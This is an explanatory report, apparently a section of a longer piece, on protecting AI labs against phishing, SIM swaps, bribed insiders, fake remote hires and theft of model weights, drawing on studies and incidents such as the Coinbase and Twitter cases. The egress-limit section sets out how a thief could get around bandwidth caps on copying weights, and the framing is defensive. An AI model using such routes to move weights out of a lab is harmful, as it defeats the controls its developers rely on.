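A help desk would need to fix these problems differently. A better rule would have stopped the calls to the large companies from succeeding, but the small ones needed software that prevented staff from moving a number until the caller had passed a check. Lee and colleagues also recommended hiding the customer's details from staff until then, so that staff couldn't give the caller hints. They advised against relying on staff training alone.

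The results are out of date. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers, and in November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that require better checks. The audit covered prepaid accounts, and the researchers saw tentative signs of stricter checks on the three contract accounts they tried. But stricter checks on callers don't make texted codes safe for a lab, because a corrupt or hacked phone-company employee can move a number without a call to customer service.

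### Whether training makes staff harder to fool

Most large companies send their employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The best trials suggest that this training does little, so it isn't a good reason for a lab to worry less about which second proof of identity it uses.

The largest recent trial of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,789 employees who received a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training after a click, some interactive and some specific to the email they had fallen for. The fifth saw only an error page.

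The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on a message about holiday policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

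The untrained group's click rate averaged about 14 per cent over the ten emails. If an attacker wrote to 20 such people and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would be about 95 per cent. For 20 trained people, it would be about 92 per cent.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of visits to the training pages lasted under ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but those who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

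An earlier experiment found that training could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a simulated phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. One possible reason is that the training page reassured people. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails.

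Later work has narrowed the disagreement, but it hasn't made training look much more useful. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested 4,554 employees and found that training helped, but a short message warning of consequences worked as well as the lesson. They concluded that people benefited from the reminder, not the content. Making the most susceptible employees complete the training didn't significantly help them.

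*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns run at a US university from 2016 to 2020. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email largely removed this effect, so badly designed training may account for some of the poor results.

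*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months of continuous training. This might be a real gain, but the rate could also have fallen because the later emails were easier to spot. The gap between the Outlook and holiday emails at UC San Diego Health shows how large that effect could be.

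None of these trials involved AI researchers or phone calls. A lab's staff may be better than hospital workers at recognising a fake page, but they would have to be far better for vigilance alone to protect the lab, because an attacker who writes to hundreds of people needs to fool only one of them.

Employees are more useful for reporting attacks. In the 2021 study by Lain and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes. The researchers calculated that if an attacker targeted 100 people at a company of 1,000, the security team would very probably have its first report within that time. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and only one or two emails a day needed a specialist's attention. Employees who expect punishment may report an attack too late. Cloudflare, which also benefited from employees' reports in 2022, deliberately did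 not reprimand the three employees who had given up their passwords.

Simple warnings also helped. People who saw a short notice that an email looked suspicious clicked about a third as often as those who saw none. But these warnings appear only when software detects something odd, and they don't appear on phone calls.

### Help-desk resets and lost keys

Hardware keys don't protect an account if an attacker can persuade the help desk to remove them, and every company that issues keys needs some way to deal with lost ones.

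Calling the employee back on a number already on file works against an attacker who has only a good story, but not against one who has also taken over that number. An in-person visit is safer for accounts that can reach weights or unpublished research. If that's impractical, the company could wait a day, warn the employee through every channel, and require confirmation from a manager who has logged in with her own key. An attacker would then have to deceive two people and hope that the real employee missed the warnings.

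A lab could test its own help desk by repeating the Princeton experiment. If 50 test calls to randomly chosen staff all failed, the lab could be 95 per cent confident that such a call works less than about 6 per cent of the time. That figure is optimistic, because the Princeton callers read from a script and a practised liar with stolen personal details would do better. The lab would learn more from repeating the test with new scripts than from making another 50 identical calls.

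Security questions are a poor way to verify the identity of someone who has lost a key. Doerfler and colleagues found that asking for an account's creation date or the answer to a security question stopped more than 90 per cent of phishers, but mostly because victims couldn't remember the answers to give them away. When genuine owners tried to recover an account, only 22 per cent passed a security question and 13 per cent gave the right creation date. The questions that owners found easy, such as where they had last logged in, were easy for phishers too.

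In the same study, only about 7 per cent of users' attempts to recover their own accounts with a printed backup code succeeded, though the sample was small. The users were members of the public, and employees with a secure place to keep a code would presumably do better.

The simplest remedy is to give every employee two security keys and have them keep one somewhere safe. An employee who loses the first can log in with the second and cancel the missing one, so the help desk doesn't have to decide whether a caller is really the employee. Someone who loses both will still need help, but that should happen rarely enough for the company to insist on meeting them in person.

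Passkeys that sync between a person's devices also reduce lost logins. But they usually sync through a personal account with a company such as Apple or Google, and someone who took over that account might be able to get the passkey. A lab can avoid this risk by accepting only passkeys whose private key can't leave the device.

The company also has to turn off the weaker ways to log in. Google doesn't let someone who fails one proof switch to an easier type, but many services do. Lee and colleagues examined the login settings of 145 websites and found ten that recommended a secure method while suggesting texted codes or personal questions as a backup. On 17 of the sites, an attacker who had taken over a phone number needed nothing else to log in, because a text could both reset the password and serve as the second proof. Nine of the 17 had still not fixed this after the researchers told them.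 The researchers also examined business MFA products from three suppliers and judged that two gave customers too little control over the balance between security and convenience. A lab that has bought keys for everyone should check that its login system can refuse every other login method.

### Stolen sessions and connected apps

An employee's browser usually keeps her session token in a small file called a cookie, which malicious software on her computer can copy. An attacker who loads the cookie into his own browser is logged in as her without seeing the login page. The Google study provides little evidence about this risk, because it counted the challenges that hijackers met at login and a stolen cookie may not trigger one.

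Shorter sessions reduce how long a stolen cookie works, and Twilio made its employees' sessions renew more often after its breach. But an intruder can do a lot in a few hours, and the ShinyHunters attack took only three. Companies probably gain more by requiring another touch of the security key before sensitive actions, which the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends, and by refusing connections from devices they don't manage. A newer approach ties the cookie to a private number stored in the computer, so a copy doesn't work on another machine. Security keys protect the login itself in much the same way.

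These measures work less well if the attacker controls the employee's computer, because he can wait for her to log in and then act from there. In October 2026, the attackers who stole from Binance launched the theft from a wallet developer's computer. A key that the employee has to touch still limits him, because he must get her to touch it at the right moment. He might do this by making his request appear when she is expecting one of her own. For the most sensitive actions, a separate device that displays what the employee is approving would be safer.

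An app that an employee connects to company systems, like the tampered tool in the 2025 Salesforce attacks, receives its own token. That token may keep working after the security team resets the employee's password or replaces her key, so the team also has to find the app and revoke its access.

Requiring an administrator to approve each app burdens an AI developer more than most companies, because its staff constantly want to connect coding agents and other new tools. If approval takes weeks, people will look for ways round it. A lab could let staff freely connect apps that use only test data, and require approval for apps that access chat, research documents or code. The case for these limits is based on the incidents and on how the permissions work. Login trials can't measure how effective the limits are, because the login works normally in these attacks.

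### Suppliers outside the company's login system

Some suppliers are part of the login itself. Okta, a login company, used Twilio as one of two providers to deliver its customers' login codes by text. *Detecting Scatter Swine*, published by Okta, says that Twilio told Okta on 8 August 2022 that the intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta, which then moved its texts to the other provider. A business could therefore have been exposed through Twilio without dealing with Twilio directly. The 93 Authy users had a similar problem, since an attacker who adds a device to someone's account may be able to generate that person's codes. A company that accepts only hardware keys doesn't depend on either service for its employees' logins.

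A lab can apply the same rules to suppliers' staff who work in its own systems as it does to its employees. It can issue them keys, accept only approved devices and put older software behind a login page that requires both. Cloudflare put its own older applications behind such a page by routing access through a central gateway. This is more work for a lab with thousands of contractors, some of whom stay only a few weeks, but far fewer of them can reach a restricted model.

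A lab has less control over data in a supplier's systems. OpenAI could have given every employee a hardware key and still lost customers' details through Mixpanel, because the attacker targeted Mixpanel's staff. A contract can require phishing-resistant logins and a strict reset procedure, but the lab usually has to trust the supplier's staff to follow them unless it also negotiates the right to make test calls to the supplier's help desk. Sending suppliers less data, for example by leaving out customers' email addresses, is more dependable because it limits what an attacker can steal even if the supplier's staff are fooled.

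## Bribed insiders and the controls that limit them

A hardware key keeps out an attacker who has tricked an employee into giving up her password, but it doesn't help if she has agreed to log in for him. Lapsus$ advertised for employees willing to do that. Several later cases give some idea of what such help costs and how companies discover it.

### What attackers offer and what they get

*Protecting Our Customers* (2025), by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, reports that criminals paid the company's overseas support agents to copy customers' names, addresses, account balances and pictures of identity documents. The agents had no access to passwords or funds, so the criminals contacted customers, posed as Coinbase staff and talked some of them into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase in return for keeping the theft quiet. The company refused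 and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' conviction.

Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that employed some of the agents. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, reports the suit's claim that a worker in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024. She allegedly photographed up to 200 customer accounts a day and received $200 per picture. Coinbase's overseas agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so 25 pictures would have brought in more than a year's pay. The lawyers who filed the suit have a reason to make the conspiracy sound large, and $40,000 a day is hard to believe, but a much smaller payment could have tempted someone on that salary.

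The suit also alleges that team leaders and managers took part, and that TaskUs fired 226 people because it could not tell who was involved. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two employees who stole data. It blames a wider campaign that also recruited employees of Coinbase's other suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. The people behind the bribes appear to be in their teens and twenties and from the Com, the network that produced Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider.

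Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* informed customers that the company's own monitoring had detected the improper access. If the suit's dates are right, the thefts went on for about four months before TaskUs fired its staff in January. Roberts (2025), in *Coinbase's $1.5 billion windfall*, reports that Coinbase recorded $307 million in expenses for the theft in one quarter. An AI developer should worry most about the photographs, because software that blocks downloads can't stop someone from photographing a screen. A training recipe or a customer's conversation might fit in a few pictures, though terabytes of model weights could not.

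CrowdStrike, a security company, caught its insider sooner. It fired an employee in October 2025 for sending pictures of his screen to outsiders. The hackers confirmed they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The technology news site The Stack reports that they also said he had sent them login cookies, but that the company caught him before they could use them. CrowdStrike says nobody got into its systems. The hackers still put the pictures on Telegram and at first passed them off as proof of a break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*.

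In *You'll never need to work again*, the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, gives a rare first-hand account of receiving such an offer. Someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa messaged him in July 2025 and offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his laptop. The recruiter later raised the share to 25 per cent and promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000. Tidy consulted an editor and played along for three days. When he stalled, his phone began receiving login prompts every minute or so. The BBC's security team cut him off from all its systems as a precaution.

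The recruiter wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access. Attackers outside a company often have to guess who is worth bribing, so a lab gains some protection by not advertising which employees can reach its weights. The login prompts also show that refusing a bribe may not stop the attacker. Tidy had planned to consult the BBC's security experts the next morning, but the prompts started first. A lab would want employees to report an offer immediately, before the attacker tries something else.

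Other bribes have been much smaller. In 2018, a phone company's sales representative accepted about $500 a day to move customers' numbers to other SIM cards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Thubron, in *Former mobile carrier worker sentenced for role in SIM-swapping attacks*, puts his total at $2,325 and the number of people targeted at 19 or more. In 2021, a store manager received $1,000 per swap and a share of the proceeds, Malwarebytes reports in *Store manager admits SIM swapping his customers* (2024). Investigators traced the bitcoin payments to his account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Telecommunications Company Manager Admits Role in SIM Swapping Scheme* (2024).

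A fraud against the phone company AT&T shows how a briber can adapt. Muhammad Fahd paid call-centre employees to unlock phones for use on other networks. In April 2013 AT&T changed its unlocking procedure, and the employees he had bribed left or lost their jobs. The Record reports that Fahd then hired a developer to write malicious software and bribed another employee to install it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* reports nearly two million unlocked phones and more than $200 million in losses. Restricting what employees may do by hand is therefore not enough if a bribed employee can install software. Anthropic lets only approved software run on its devices, which should make that harder.

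States also bribe employees. US prosecutors showed that a Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, a luxury watch and at least $200,000. In return, he looked up the private details of critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in 2022. Prosecutors allege that a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job was to keep the site running. The New York Times reported that Twitter learned about him from Western intelligence officials. Twitter suspended him, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

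Twitter could have prevented much of this by not letting an engineer open accounts he had no reason to see. The payments were similar in size to those in the criminal cases, so the size of a bribe doesn't show whether a government is paying it.

Researchers at frontier labs earn too much for $25,000 to tempt many of them. But labs also rely on support agents and contractors who earn far less, and a group without the money to bribe a researcher may be able to bribe one of them.

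### Employees hired under false names

North Korea gets inside access without bribery by having its IT workers apply for remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Their main aim is to earn wages for their government. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, announced that it had hired one as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and he cleared a background check because the identity he used belonged to a real American. His photograph was a stock picture he had altered with AI. The company sent him a laptop. Its security software raised an alert when malware started loading, and staff isolated the machine within about half an hour.

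These workers often need an accomplice in the United States to receive the laptop and keep it running, so that they seem to be working there. The US Department of Justice said in July 2025 that an accomplice in Arizona had helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies and earn more than $17 million. Most of the workers wanted a salary, but they could also steal from their employers. In another case, prosecutors said that a worker had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

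RAND's experts thought only states had a real chance of placing a trained agent in a job. North Korea's version takes little espionage training, because the worker only has to be a competent programmer and keep using a false name. A company can defeat it cheaply by meeting each new employee in person, checking their face against an identity document and handing over the laptop at that meeting. This is easy for a lab whose researchers work in an office, but harder with remote contractors, whom an outside firm may have hired without meeting them.

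### What studies of insiders found

The *CPNI Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), from the UK government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, is the fullest British study. It examined about 120 cases from the public and private sectors. Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases, ideology in 20 per cent, a wish for recognition in 14 per cent, loyalty to friends, family or country in another 14 per cent, and revenge in 6 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the insiders had joined the organisation intending to harm it. About three-quarters acted on their own initiative after joining.

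Permanent staff accounted for 88 per cent of the cases and contractors for 7 per cent. This doesn't show that contractors are safer, since the study had no figures for how many contractors the organisations employed or how much access they had. Coinbase's losses came through contractors because they were the ones who could open customers' accounts.

The evidence on length of service is mixed. Most of the British insiders had been in their jobs for less than five years. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre, which has collected insider cases since 2001, found longer service in a 2012 study of fraud at American financial companies. Those insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before they started the fraud, and another 32 months passed before anyone noticed. Long service is therefore a poor reason to exempt someone from controls.

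CERT found that many insiders who took intellectual property did so within about a month of leaving, often for a competitor. A lab should check what people copied in the weeks both before and after they resigned. But that check would have missed Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files for about a year while he still worked there.

CERT and the US Secret Service also studied warning signs in 49 cases where insiders had sabotaged computer systems. In 80 per cent of cases, the person's behaviour had worried colleagues or managers beforehand, and in 92 per cent, a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, had triggered the attack. These figures are less useful than they look, because investigators searched for warning signs after they knew who was guilty, and nearly everyone has a bad experience at work at some point. Sabotage by an angry employee also differs from secretly selling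 access, which may not follow any dispute.

Later work has not produced a reliable profile. Marigold Black and colleagues reviewed the literature for RAND in 2022 and found that traits such as narcissism and deceitfulness were more common among people who deliberately harmed their employers. But people can hide such traits in an interview, and companies keep many insider cases quiet, so the known cases may be unrepresentative. All these studies also contain little about online gangs that offer money to thousands of strangers, the threat that Coinbase and CrowdStrike faced.

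### What vetting can and cannot detect

Vetting works best on facts about the past. It can expose a false name, an invented degree, a criminal record or a large debt. It would probably have caught some of the 6 per cent in the British study who joined to do harm. But it can't predict whether an honest recruit will have a gambling problem in three years, or whether someone will threaten her family.

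Tests meant to predict betrayal flag many more loyal employees than disloyal ones, because few employees are disloyal. The US National Research Council's 2003 review of lie detectors gives an example in which 10 of an organisation's 10,000 employees are spies and a fairly accurate test catches 8 of them. The test would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so the organisation would have to investigate 200 innocent people for each spy it found, and it would still miss two spies. The example assumes favourable conditions for the test. A lab that screened its researchers this way would lose many more loyal researchers than disloyal ones.

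Repeating simple checks is more promising. An employer can recheck debts and outside jobs every year or two, at least for the few people who can access model weights. James Robinson, security chief at the company Netskope, suggested to The Stack that companies adjust people's risk group when they are on trial or have given notice. This is easier than trying to judge character, and it relies on facts the company already has. It still won't identify a contented employee who is offered an unexpectedly large bribe.

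### Fewer people, and two for each action

Since vetting will miss some people, a lab also needs controls that work when an employee is already helping an attacker. It can start by reducing the number of employees who can do serious damage alone.

Suppose each person with access to model weights has a 1 per cent chance of taking a bribe in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one takes a bribe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the lab instead limits access to 10 people and adopts two-person authorisation, an attacker needs two people who will take a bribe. The chance that at least two of the ten will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.4 per cent. The table shows how much each change contributes.

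| People with access | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

If 100 people have access, two-person authorisation alone still leaves a one in four chance that an attacker can bribe two of them, because there are many possible pairs. Reducing the number of people with access helps more, and combining the two measures helps far more than either alone.

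The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful, since the first worker in the Coinbase case allegedly recruited colleagues. If someone who takes a bribe has a one in five chance of recruiting one of the other nine, the 0.4 per cent rises to about 2.3 per cent. The second person may not need a bribe either, because a colleague who approves requests all day may stop reading them. If an honest colleague would approve a false request half the time, the risk is about 5 per cent.

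Cutting access can also make each remaining person a more attractive target. An attacker with a fixed budget can offer each of ten people ten times as much as he could offer each of a hundred. If this raised each person's chance of accepting to 5 per cent, the chance of finding two who accept would be about 9 per cent. That is still far below 63 per cent, but it is twenty times the figure in the original calculation.

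If two administrators can each turn off the approval rule alone, the chance that at least one of them takes a bribe is about 2 per cent, nearly five times the risk from the ten people the rule applies to. Changes to the rule and to the software that enforces it should therefore need two people as well. An attacker may also get around the rule without bribing anyone. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 used one developer's stolen credentials from another developer's computer, so each approval should have to come from a separate device.

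The calculation is too pessimistic because it omits the chance that people who turn down a bribe will report it. If each of 50 people who refuse has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that none of them does is about 0.5 per cent. An attacker who works through a list of employees is therefore likely to alert the company. Lapsus$ avoided this problem by advertising publicly and letting interested employees come to it.

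Time limits on access also help protect against bribed insiders and stolen accounts. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its approval system for access to model weights was in use and that each permission expired automatically. A bribed employee has to request access when the attacker wants it, and the request leaves a record with a reason that someone can check later. An outsider who takes over her account after her permission expires cannot use it to access the weights.

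Time limits on access don't reduce the number of people an attacker could usefully bribe, because anyone allowed to request access is still a potential target. A lab where only three people have access at any moment might have 300 who could get it within hours.

### Slowing down a copy

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave, is especially useful for model weights because they are so large. At 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes takes about 23 days. Even a bribed engineer with every permission she needs would have to keep the transfer going that long without anyone noticing.

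Anthropic announced its own limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, alongside its ASL-3 protections. It called the limits preliminary and has not published the rates. It described them as more unusual than its other controls, most of which other security-conscious companies already use. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. To set the limits, it also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

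The 23 days depend on several assumptions:

- **The thief needs all 2 terabytes.** Weights can be stored less precisely, at some cost in quality. A version a quarter of the size would take less than six days.
- **There is only one way out.** If ten connections each allow 1 megabyte a second and the thief uses them all, the full copy takes just over two days and the smaller one about 14 hours.
- **The data leaves over the network.** Someone who can plug in a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second needs a little over an hour.
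- **Somebody is watching.** A slow transfer gives defenders time, but it doesn't stop the thief if nobody uses that time.

Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, so an average company would have a fair chance of noticing one before a 23-day transfer finished. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. To make the transfer take that long, the lab would have to lower its cap on transfer speed to about 0.19 megabytes a second. These medians cover companies of all kinds, and a company that raises an alarm when traffic leaves its most sensitive network should do better.

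The cap also has to be high enough to serve customers. A token of text averages about four characters, so 1 megabyte a second allows roughly 250,000 tokens a second. A popular chatbot may need more, and its developer would then have to set a separate limit for each group of machines. Each group that runs the model holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief could take a different part from each. The developer therefore has to monitor the total data sent as well as each connection, and consider that a thief might disguise parts of the weights as ordinary answers to customers.

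Egress limits do very little to protect anything smaller. At the same rate, the 37 gigabytes of source code that Lapsus$ once published would take about ten hours to copy, and a 50-megabyte folder of research notes would take less than a minute. A lab that wants to protect its methods has to rely more on limiting who can read them.

### Monitoring, and equal rules for contractors

Monitoring can catch insiders whom other controls don't stop. It works best when a company has defined normal access in advance. If the system links each account a support agent opens to a customer's request, an agent who opens 200 accounts in a day stands out, and the system could refuse to open accounts that have no request. Without that link, an investigator has to guess which accounts the agent had a legitimate reason to open. Twitter's logs apparently recorded what Alzabarah had viewed, but the company acted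 only after it heard about him from outside.

Innocent behaviour often looks suspicious. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told The Stack that an unusual download might be theft, or it might be an employee preparing to work on a long flight. Researchers also move large files and try new tools more than most office workers, so a lab should expect many false alarms. Decoys produce fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. A lab can create a folder that looks like unreleased model weights, then investigate anyone who opens it. Anthropic says it uses this sort of deception technology.

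Monitoring staff are insiders too, and may be able to see more than anyone else. A lab can reduce the risk they pose by letting them read logs but not delete them, and by having a different team review their access. The Stack reported in late 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hiring staff to work on insider risk. The hiring suggests that both companies take the problem seriously, though it doesn't show that they have solved it.

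Contractors need the same rules as employees when they can reach the same material. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to use controls equivalent to its own, including MFA, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. That rule is sensible for the weights, and Coinbase's experience is a reason to apply it to customer support as well. A developer could let a support agent see only the conversation a customer has asked about, and hide the customer's name until the agent needs it, so that an agent who photographed the screen would have less to sell.

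Pay also affects the risk of bribery, although it isn't usually a security control. A company that saves money by outsourcing support to people on $5,000 a year also makes them cheaper to bribe. Even at double that salary, $200 a picture would have been attractive, so limits on access would still provide most of the protection. But better pay and more secure jobs would give agents more to lose, and might make them more willing to report a colleague who had approached them.

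### What these controls cost

All these measures slow people down. If 50 researchers each wait ten minutes for an approval four times a day, the lab loses about 33 hours of work every day, and the colleagues who approve the requests also lose time. A lab can limit the delays by reserving two-person authorisation for actions that expose whole models or many customers' data. It can also build tools that let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, so most of them never need approval. If approvals are too slow, people will share accounts or keep private copies, and the lab will be less secure than before.

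Compartments also slow research, an effect that is harder to measure. Researchers often make progress by hearing about a problem in another team, and this happens less when a lab restricts its methods to those who need them. A company that expects competitors to catch up within months may reasonably accept some extra risk of theft for faster research. The case for accepting that risk is stronger for a minor training trick than for a complete set of weights, which few people need to copy.

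Monitoring can also damage trust. Chase Thiel and colleagues found in a survey and an experiment that employees who knew their employer was watching them were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behaviour. The experiment involved minor cheating, so it is weak evidence on whether monitoring makes employees more likely to sell secrets. Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT argued in 2016 that employers should combine controls with better treatment of staff, because people who feel supported have less reason to turn against the company. Their evidence was a small survey, which can't show that good treatment prevents betrayal, but employers lose little by following the advice.

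Suspicion of insiders rarely falls equally on all staff. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the US government's campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. Frontier labs employ many researchers from China. If a lab screened them more harshly than others, some would probably go to competitors or return home with what they knew, which the screening was supposed to prevent. Rules based on what a person can access avoid singling anyone out, and they also cover an American engineer who takes a bribe from a teenager over Telegram.

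Whistleblowers have reason to worry, because an employee who copies documents to show a regulator may look just like one who copies them for a competitor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the memo criticising OpenAI's security, said the company later fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers and that the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns. Whoever is right, a colleague who followed the dispute might hesitate before raising a similar concern.

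California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The channel offers little anonymity if the security team can see who opened the reporting page. A lab could exclude that page from monitoring, publish a list of what it records, and require someone outside management to approve any investigation of an employee who has raised a safety concern. A thief might pose as a whistleblower to delay an investigation, but the lab could still suspend his access to the weights while someone independent reviewed the case.
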